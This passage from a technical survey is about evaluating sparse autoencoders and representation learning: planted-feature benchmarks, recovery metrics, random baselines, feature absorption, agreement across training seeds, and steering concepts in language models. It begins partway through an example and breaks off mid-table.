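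Either method can give a higher score than the other. Suppose the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and they fire independently with equal variance. An autoencoder has learned both directions exactly, but its encoder measures each strength by taking the dot product of x with the direction. For the first feature this gives c₁ + 0.6c₂, which correlates with c₁ at only 1/√1.36 = 0.86. Now suppose two perpendicular planted features always fire together at equal strength, and one learned feature points along their sum. Its strength correlates perfectly with both of theirs, although its direction matches neither.

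| Case | Cosine similarity | Correlation of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Exact direction, contaminated reading | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| One learned feature for two planted ones | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The first feature detects its concept imperfectly, but adding its direction to the activations would change the right concept. The second feature detects both concepts perfectly in this data, but using it to change one would also change the other.

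The first case is common in practice. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, planted 6,144 features in 768 dimensions. A standard autoencoder's directions matched the planted ones at 0.970 on average, but its feature strengths correlated with the planted strengths at only 0.780. When the researchers kept the directions and searched for the best strengths separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.962, so the encoder caused most of the error. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related limit for noisy data whose features are either on or off. If a feature's direction overlaps with another's, no function of a single weighted sum of the activations can give, for every input, the exact probability that the feature is on.

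A report should specify which comparison it used, because "MCC" can mean either one. Choi and colleagues use it for the correlation of strengths, while other papers on autoencoders use it for the average cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity also has a chance level. The best of m random directions has a cosine of roughly √(2 · ln m / dimensions) with a planted one, which is the formula for chance correlations with dimensions in place of samples. This is about 0.15 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and 0.40 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions (a more exact calculation gives 0.35).

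### Best matches and one-to-one matches

Suppose there are three perpendicular planted features. An autoencoder has learned the first one twice, and its third feature points along the sum of the other two. The score depends on who gets to choose a partner:

| Matching rule | Matched similarities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned feature for each planted one | 1, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Best planted feature for each learned one | 1, 1, 0.71 | 0.90 |
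| One-to-one (Hungarian algorithm) | 1, 0.71, 0 | 0.57 |

Picking the best learned match for each planted feature hides the merger. Picking the best planted match for each learned feature also hides the missing planted features. One-to-one matching reveals both problems in this case.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the largest standard test of this kind. It plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 firing per sample. The most common feature fires in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 1 in 2,000.

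Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can fire only when its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of each parent fires at a time. The benchmark also correlates the features' firing by drawing normal variables with a chosen correlation matrix, one per feature. A feature fires when its variable exceeds a threshold.

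Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 learned features, because a real model probably has more concepts than any autoencoder has room for. They report three scores for recovery:

- **MCC** is the average absolute cosine similarity after one-to-one matching.
- **Uniqueness** takes the best planted match of every learned feature and divides the number of different matches by the number of learned features. In the example with three features it is 2/3.
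- **F1** treats each learned feature as a detector of its best match. It combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the planted feature's firings that it catches).

With 4,096 learned features, a perfect MCC would still leave 12,288 planted features, three quarters of the total, without a match, because MCC scores only matched pairs.

| Type of autoencoder | How it limits active features | Result |
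|---|---|---|
| Standard | penalty on the total strength | weak on every score with deeper trees, but the best MCC when strengths vary widely |
| BatchTopK | keeps the strongest features across a batch of inputs | between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit |
| JumpReLU | learns a threshold for each feature | close to BatchTopK |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 features must each reconstruct the input alone | best MCC and F1, poor reconstruction |
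| Matching Pursuit | picks features one at a time, subtracting each contribution before the next choice | best reconstruction, poor MCC and F1 |

How well an autoencoder reconstructs activations is therefore a poor measure of how well it recovers the planted features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better, but its MCC and F1 scores fell. It had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

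A Matryoshka autoencoder achieved the best F1, about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was present. The comparison somewhat favours the regression because it had labels and a tuned threshold for each feature, while an autoencoder feature counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

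### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a more crowded space, with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features fired per sample, and there were no correlations or trees. The autoencoders had 3,200 learned features and a target of 20 active ones. A planted feature counted as recovered if its best match had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

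When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance of the activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 planted features. BatchTopK found 3. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 99.9%. In the other setting, some features fired in 6% of samples and others in 3 per million. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

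This test is much harder than SynthSAEBench. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the overlaps between feature directions add up to noise with a standard deviation nearly half as large as a typical feature's strength. Even if all 3,200 directions were known, dozens of inactive features would have larger dot products with the data than a typical active one. In SynthSAEBench, the noise is about a fifth of the strength, so such mistakes would be rare.

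Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active features. But Choi and colleagues varied the number of planted features and how unequal their frequencies were, and found that TopK failed earlier than the standard autoencoder. With 9,216 equally common features in 768 dimensions, TopK's directions matched the planted ones at 0.23, compared with 0.78 for the standard autoencoder.

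The two teams that used SynthSAEBench also got different results for Matryoshka autoencoders, which ranked first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso but last of four when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own versions on the benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues used different training settings and a different score, the average best match. Until someone tests both training setups under one score, a ranking of autoencoder types applies only to the setup that produced it.

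Choi and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders generally recover planted features well when the features are few and equally common, but that recovery falls sharply as features become more numerous and their frequencies more unequal. This may explain why earlier studies reported both success and failure. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and searches for the best feature strengths for each input throughout training. It recovered nearly all directions and strengths in all 16 settings, so the failures of other types of sparse autoencoder don't show that the task is impossible. However, the planted features in those settings fired independently, so the results don't cover features that are correlated or arranged in trees.

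Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND, another method without an encoder, on SynthSAEBench, which has both. BeFOND recovered directions more accurately than the autoencoders they compared it with and detected rare features with few errors. Its features compete repeatedly to explain each input, so iterative search doesn't necessarily cause the overfitting seen in Matching Pursuit.

### Random baselines on language models

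A real model has no planted directions to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether ordinary quality scores could distinguish a trained autoencoder from a partly random one. They built three baselines. The first freezes the decoder's directions at random values, the second lets them change but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, and the third freezes the encoder.

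The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Probing measures how well the single most informative learned feature predicts a concept. Causal editing measures whether changing learned features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
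| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches trained autoencoders on all three scores, so the paper's conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong. The abstract compares the trained network with whichever baseline did best on each score. Across two models, three layers and two types of autoencoder, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The gaps were often small, though, which supports the paper's narrower point that a good score alone is weak evidence.

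The second baseline is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can be written as 0.8u + 0.6v, where u is the start and v is any direction perpendicular to u. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random u is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so v can point almost straight at that concept. The learned feature can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the concept, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction, so the baseline's success at causal editing may reflect real learning.

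A different control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, autoencoders trained on Pythia language models with random weights scored similarly to those trained on the real models, both on reconstruction and on how well an automatic description predicts when a feature fires. A random network's activations still contain information about the input words, so these features may describe the text more than anything the model has learned.

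### Which benchmark scores track recovery

Planted features also allow a test of the quality scores themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders of five types on SynthSAEBench and ran artificial versions of three scores from SAEBench, the standard benchmark collection:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier for a concept on the k most informative learned features.
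- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the N learned features that matter most to one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes stay intact.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on data where two concepts always coincide, removes the N learned features tied to the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The table shows the rank correlation of each score with MCC, for concepts that the autoencoders had room to learn.

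| Score | Few features (k = 1 or N = 10) | Many features (k = 16 or N = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single planted features | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, logical combinations | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Only sparse probing tracked recovery at every setting. But its accuracy with 16 features exceeded 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so it can't rank the better ones. SCR placed 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders above an artificial one that had the true directions and strengths. On Gemma-2-2B, TPP and SCR scores with N = 500 fell as training progressed, and Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics.

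These correlations depend on the planted data. When Chanin changed how often features fire or how much their strengths vary, the correlation between SCR and MCC at N = 10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 among trained autoencoders. Each variant had only five autoencoders, so the exact values mean little, but a score that works on one planted data set may not work on another.

In a control on Gemma, Chanin shuffled a trained autoencoder's decoder, giving every learned feature another feature's direction. Sparse probing stayed at 0.86 and the automatic interpretability score at 0.79, because both use only the encoder. The causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and TPP and SCR dropped to about zero. Probing tracked MCC on planted data, presumably because encoders and decoders usually improve together. A random autoencoder with the same number of active features still scored 0.74 on probing, so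 testers should compare probing results with that baseline rather than with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Merging, splitting and absorption

Correlated features are hard for sparse autoencoders because the pressure to use few features can favour the wrong ones. Suppose the planted features "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular, each fires with strength 1, and "dog" fires only when "animal" does. An autoencoder with the correct directions has a total strength of 2 whenever a dog appears. Another autoencoder could learn a "dog" feature along the sum of the two directions and use its "animal" feature only for other animals. Its reconstruction would still be exact, but a dog would activate one feature instead of two, with a total strength of √2, or about 1.41.

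This is called absorption. The "animal" feature has a cosine similarity of 1 with its planted direction, but it does not activate on dogs. Only recall, and therefore F1, shows this failure. The "dog" feature has perfect precision and recall, but its cosine similarity is 0.71. Tests of hierarchical features therefore need both cosine similarity and classification scores such as F1.

The same pressure causes both merging and splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives "red triangle" as an example of merging, where one learned feature replaces "red" and "triangle" because the two often occur together. In its example of splitting, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single punctuation feature. Having too few features in the autoencoder also favours merging, because a mixture reduces the reconstruction error more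 than leaving one feature out.

According to the theory in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), correlated features can remain separate instead of merging if the data contain suitable other combinations. A parent feature such as "animal" and a child such as "dog" are unstable as separate features. Absorption stabilises them by turning "animal" into "animal, but not a dog", which never fires together with "dog". *HiPACE* (2026) derives thresholds at which a child absorbs its parent. In its synthetic tests, the thresholds shifted with the training method, as predicted.

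Training may not reach the solution the theory describes. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on planted features, some nested inside others, and found neither full recovery nor any mergers. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine similarity was 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many features were active. The runs cover only 10 of 165 planned combinations of settings. The surplus of active features suggests that sparsity pressure was weak in those ten, so stronger pressure might still produce mergers.

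SynthSAEBench gives only limited evidence on the effect of correlation between features, because the correlations it tests are all weak. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened them, most types of autoencoder explained more variance, F1 fell slightly and MCC showed no clear trend. Under their recipe, the normal variables behind two features typically correlate at about 0.05 in the standard version. At higher settings, a rule that keeps the correlation matrix valid scales the correlations down, so the typical value can't exceed roughly 0.08. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about concepts that nearly always occur together.

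### How far planted data resemble a language model

In planted data, every concept is a single direction and activations are sums of a few such directions, but some concepts in real models seem to need several dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, how strongly the features correlate or how deep their hierarchies go.

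The SynthSAEBench paper presents its benchmark as a lower bound, because an autoencoder that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is very unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the planted data is no harder than real data in other ways. The paper estimates that the benchmark's planted directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, with a typical closest neighbour at a cosine similarity of 0.15. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the closest neighbour is at about 0.35, so an autoencoder could fail there and still work on a language model.

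Good recovery of planted features doesn't guarantee good results on a language model either. TopK autoencoders recovered nearly every planted feature in one setting, but on Gemma they were no easier to distinguish from their random baselines than the other types of autoencoder.

Real activations can also have properties that planted data leave out. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports that some networks add a large constant offset to their activations. Learned features that point away from the offset are dead, meaning they never fire. With identical settings, 72% of the features were dead on the protein model AlphaFold3 and almost none on the language model GPT-2. Subtracting the mean activation first removed most of these deaths. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead features on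 every language model they tried, so leaving the offset out of planted data probably matters more for protein and vision models.

A tester can measure some of these properties on the real model, such as the offset and the spread of activation sizes, and build them into the planted data. Others, such as the number of features and their correlations, cannot be measured, so it is better to vary them and report the settings at which recovery fails than to give a score for one setting.

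## Testing agreement between training runs when factors are unknown

Without known or planted factors, a tester can still check whether a method finds the same features in every training run. If the data and the training objective determine the factors, two runs that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights should learn the same features, apart from changes that the recovery class allows. If the runs disagree, a label on one of their features may describe only that run and not the data.

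Agreement between runs doesn't show that the features are right. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, has no random start. If size and position are positively correlated and have equal variance, it returns their sum and difference every time. Sparse autoencoders can also share an error across runs, because the pressure that causes absorption is the same in every run.

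Two runs can disagree even when all their features are correct, because an autoencoder with fewer features than the data has factors may recover a different subset of the factors in each run. If two runs each learned a random 4,096 of 16,384 true features exactly, they would share only about a quarter of their features.

### Consistent features and correct features

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, give the two properties separate names. A method has statistical identifiability if any two optimal runs, f and f′, satisfy

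‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x,

where h is some change from the recovery class and ε is a small tolerance. Structural identifiability replaces the second run with the true factors, so every run has to be close to the truth and not just to the other runs.

The structural property implies the statistical one. If the recovery class allows only reordering and flipped signs, and two runs are each within δ of the true factors, they are within 2δ of each other. So when two runs disagree, at least one has an error of at least half the distance between them. For example, if the directions two runs learned for the same factor are 60 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.5), at least one must be 30 degrees or more from the true direction, so its cosine similarity to the true direction is at most 0.87. Agreement between runs doesn't limit their error, because both could be wrong in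 the same way.

The paper proves that the hidden layers of many networks are nearly the same across runs, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The proof assumes that the runs compute the same outputs and that the layers after the hidden one barely stretch or compress distances. The second condition is hard to check in a large network. In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, where the researchers could control this distortion, less distortion went with closer agreement between runs. But even exact agreement up to a rotation would leave individual features undetermined, because a rotation can mix any two of them.

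### Independent component analysis as a repair

Linear ICA can often remove the rotation without labels. It first whitens the features, then searches for the rotation whose outputs are furthest from normally distributed. This works because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables being added. If the factors are normal, all rotations give equally normal outputs and the method fails.

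Nelson and colleagues tested the repair on pairs of independently trained networks: the small language model Pythia-160M, the image classifier ResNet-18, and masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. The table gives the average distance between the two networks' representations of the same input, as a share of the largest distance between any two inputs. They fitted the best rotation, which also allows rescaling, using both networks' representations, but applied ICA to each network separately.

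| Pair of networks | Reordering only | ICA, then reordering | Best rotation | Share of the gap that ICA closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |

ICA narrowed the gap in every case, but by more than half only once, and it narrowed the gap least for the language model. The researchers measured all these distances on the networks' training data, so the values may be somewhat optimistic.

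They also checked the repaired features against known factors. On Shapes3D, ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's modularity score from 0.34 to 0.79. On MPI3D, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. They used the known factors to choose the training settings, so these are best-case results. Shapes3D also suits the method well because its factors are exactly independent, as the method assumes.

### Comparing the runs

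A test of agreement has seven steps:

1. Train at least five networks with the same data and settings but different starting weights.
2. Run them all on the same new inputs. Drop the dead features and note how many each run has.
3. For each pair of runs, compute the similarity between every feature of one and every feature of the other. Correlations over inputs work for any two networks. Cosine similarities between directions only make sense for autoencoders trained on the same activations.
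4. Match the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm.
5. Plot all the matched similarities, not just their average.
6. Repeat the matching with features that cannot have learned the factors, to get a chance level.
7. For each feature, report the share of other runs in which it reappears.

Random directions are the easiest control for step 6, but they match so poorly that nearly any trained autoencoder will beat them. A stricter control is the same kind of autoencoder trained on the activations of a network with random weights.

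Five runs give ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each run appears in four of them. The sample size to report is therefore the number of runs.

### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

Researchers used agreement to choose between VAEs before they applied it to sparse autoencoders. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) introduced Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), a method for selecting training settings without labels. The researchers trained many VAEs for each setting and compared each one with others that differed only in seed.

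For two VAEs, UDR fills a matrix with the similarities between their features, using either rank correlations or lasso weights. It ignores features that carry almost no information about the input. Each remaining feature scores

(largest similarity)² / (sum of its similarities).

A feature with similarities 0.9, 0.1 and 0 scores 0.81, while one with 0.6, 0.6 and 0 scores 0.30 because it has no clear match. UDR averages these scores over both VAEs, and a VAE's final score is the median over its comparisons.

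The method assumes that disentangled VAEs resemble one another, while VAEs that mix the factors each do so differently. Duan and colleagues base this on a theory of VAE training in which the usual design pushes the decoder to respond to different features in perpendicular ways, which removes the freedom to rotate them. Across 5,400 VAEs, UDR ranked training settings much as scores that use known factors did on dSprites and Shapes3D. UDR also has an advantage when several descriptions are equally valid. Scores that use known factors penalise a VAE that represents colour by hue and saturation if the tester's list uses red, green and blue, but UDR only requires the runs to represent colour the same way.

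The assumption is less safe when factors are correlated. When Träuble and colleagues trained VAEs on Shapes3D images with correlated factors, the models typically learned the sum and difference of those factors instead of each factor separately. If every run did this, the runs would get a high UDR score even though their representations mix the factors.

### Seeds and sparse autoencoders

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features. They used the same 8 billion tokens (pieces of text) in the same order for both. They matched features between the two autoencoders twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

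The runs shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The similarities on Pythia fell into two clusters, close matches and poor ones, so an average would have described few of the features. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear automatically generated descriptions, so a convincing description is not evidence that a feature will reappear in another run.

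Agreement between training runs was lower for larger autoencoders and for those with more active features per input. Longer training increased it. Standard autoencoders had higher agreement than TopK ones.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable figure in *Position*, which argues that researchers should prioritise consistency. They average the cosine similarities of matched features between two runs, a score they call PW-MCC, and reach 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This is compatible with the 42%, because partial matches raise the average and PW-MCC leaves out the encoder. On synthetic data with planted features, the score closely tracked how well those features were recovered. It may not do so on a language model, where all runs may share an error such as absorption.

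Ignoring the encoder matters because two autoencoders with identical directions can still describe an input differently. Suppose both have learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and each may use two of them. The activation (2, 1) equals both 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1) and 1 · (1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2. The feature with direction (0, 1) is active only in the first sum, and the feature with direction (1, 1)/√2 is active only in the second.

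Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a general version of this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* and measure how often it happens. They trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on Pythia-160M. The average matched similarity was 0.81, almost the same as Song and colleagues' figure. But when two runs processed the same input, they shared only about 23 of their 40 active features, or 40% of all the features active in either run.

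The paper tries allowing negative strengths, penalising overlap between directions that are active together, and replacing the encoder with one that refines its answer in several steps. The table adds these changes cumulatively, one row at a time.

| Autoencoder | Planted data: directions | Planted data: active features | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
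| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| + negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| + overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| + multistep encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full method is almost perfectly consistent between training runs on planted data, but slightly less consistent than plain TopK on the language model, even though it reconstructs the model's activations best. The planted data favoured the new designs because the planted strengths were negative half the time, which a TopK autoencoder can't represent with one feature. Better reconstruction and success on planted data are therefore poor substitutes for measuring agreement on the language model itself.

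#### More data and fewer features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's criterion. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner in both matchings | BatchTopK: shared | Standard: same partner in both matchings | Standard: shared |
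|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most BatchTopK features still had no close counterpart. Having the same partner in both matchings is only weak evidence that two features correspond. One such pair, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, matched a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

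These runs may also have had the same starting weights. Two of the paper's three example pairs join features with the same number (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. If so, the figures measure the effect of training on more data from the same starting weights, and agreement between runs with different seeds could be lower. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that all started from one seed. A second reference run with a new seed would show how much agreement to expect at 500 million tokens.

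The percentage of shared features can also rise because features die. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK autoencoders on the language model Pythia-70M. The percentage of living features that were shared rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting where they report the counts, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The researchers suspect that a smaller autoencoder without the penalty would learn similar features. A report should give the number of shared features next to the percentage.

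### Different features in the same subspace

When a feature from one training run doesn't reappear in another, the second run may have missed that part of the activations entirely or divided it differently. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

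About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to spelling, for example to words that begin with "Tro". Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. With more training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

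The method passed a control test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features almost disappeared, although many features still got good automatic descriptions. Checking agreement between training runs can therefore reveal a failure that automatic descriptions don't.

The directions of the unstable features occupied a subspace with fewer dimensions than those of the stable features. The main directions of this subspace in one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. The researchers suggest that the runs often end up with different coordinates within a shared subspace.

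Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this, because if another run had just ten features in that plane, at random angles, one of them would be close enough to count as a match about 94% of the time. Most of the learned features probably also included directions from outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

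### Testing groups across runs

Tests that look for groups of features should therefore compare whole groups between runs. Suppose one run stores an angle as its sine and cosine, and another does the same after moving the zero point by 45 degrees. Matched one to one, their features have a correlation of at most 0.71, but each pair predicts the other with an R² of 1. Comparing single features would make the runs seem to have found partly different things.

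For a network with channels, the tester can predict each channel of one run from each channel of another and match channels by R². Comparing heatmaps is not enough, because two runs can have equally clear blocks with different content. If the groups come from clustering, the tester should find them in some runs and check them in others.

Larger groups agree more easily by chance, so each comparison needs a chance level for its size. On average, a subspace of r dimensions out of d contains r/d of a random direction's squared length. For a plane in 768 dimensions this is 0.3%, so a close match is strong evidence of agreement. The unstable features in GPT-2 effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, and a subspace that large would contain about 60% of a random direction's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues' result is therefore evidence of a shared region, but not of small,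 recurring groups that a person could label.

### Matching features by what their removal does

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, judges matches by their effects. The test removes one feature's contribution from a layer of an image network and records the change in the network's output. It then does the same with the matched feature from another run and computes

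error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²,

summing over 500 new images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

| Image network and layer | Learned features | Matched pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

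No pairs passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so pairs rarely pass by chance. Every pair that passed in the settings tested had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold failed.

A similar error, calculated at the layer where the removal takes place, shows why. It equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

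where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their strengths across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With identical directions and equal overall strength, but ρ = 0.8, the error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 and the pair fails. Li added this cheaper check after seeing the first results. It predicted the outcome of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs, so a tester can use it to screen matches and save the full test for features that matter.

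Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the features in the second run. If the runs had merely divided the same content differently, this should have turned many poor matches into good ones. It did so for at most 11 in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048. The autoencoders and networks differ from those of Gerasimov and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict directly. But directions from two runs can span the same subspace while the features fire on different inputs, so a claim that a group recurs needs evidence about both the subspace and the inputs.

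## Testing whether features can be changed and understood separately

A feature can correlate with only one factor and still affect several when changed. Correlations describe ordinary inputs, where all the features vary together. An intervention changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, which may never happen on an ordinary input.

Suppose a network estimates the disc's size and position, which are independent. On every ordinary input, features 1 and 3 both equal the size, and feature 2 equals the position. The network's last step computes

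size estimate = 0.5 · f₁ + 0.5 · f₃,

position estimate = f₂ + 0.6 · f₁ − 0.6 · f₃.

Both estimates are always right, because f₁ and f₃ are equal and cancel in the second formula. The table shows what happens when a tester raises one feature by 1.

| Feature | Correlation with size | Correlation with position | Change in size estimate | Change in position estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
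| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.6 |

Raising feature 1 changes the position estimate more than the size estimate, even though feature 1 correlates only with size and DCI disentanglement is a perfect 1. Raising features 1 and 3 together adds 1 to the size estimate without changing the position estimate, so the pair can change size separately from position, though neither feature can on its own.

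### Steering four concepts in language models

*From Isolation to Entanglement* compares correlations with interventions in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. In some training sets, the researchers made two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occur together more often than they would by chance.

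They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the models' activations: standard, TopK, SpADE and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE). SpADE sets a feature's strength by the activation's distance from a learned point, and the SSAE learns from the difference between two sentences' activations. For comparison, they also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn each concept from labels.

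The probes had clearly higher MCC scores than the autoencoders until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. Among the autoencoders, SSAEs and TopK did best. DCI disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of autoencoder, but completeness was low. Most features therefore responded to one concept, while each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a classifier generally stopped helping after about ten.

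The high disentanglement scores call for some caution because autoencoders have far more features than there are concepts, and Joshi and colleagues found that this can raise the score even when the features are mixed. But the models' raw neurons also far outnumber the concepts and scored lower, so the number of features is unlikely to fully explain the high scores.

Mueller and colleagues then tested the features by steering, or changing a feature while the model processes a sentence. For each concept value, such as "past tense", they took the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Steering raised the log-odds of the intended concept value, but it often changed those of several unrelated ones too. Given the correlations, the researchers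 had expected each feature to affect only its own concept, perhaps weakly.

Two ratios summarise the effects. Let S(i,j) be the change in value j after steering the feature for value i. Then

selectivity of i = |S(i,i)| / Σⱼ |S(i,j)|,

independence of i = |S(i,i)| / Σⱼ |S(j,i)|,

where j runs over the values of the other three concepts. The sums leave out values of the same concept because making a sentence more like news should make it less like science. Selectivity is low when one feature changes many concepts. Independence is low when many features change one concept. The table gives the mean for each type of autoencoder, with the best single value in parentheses.

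| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
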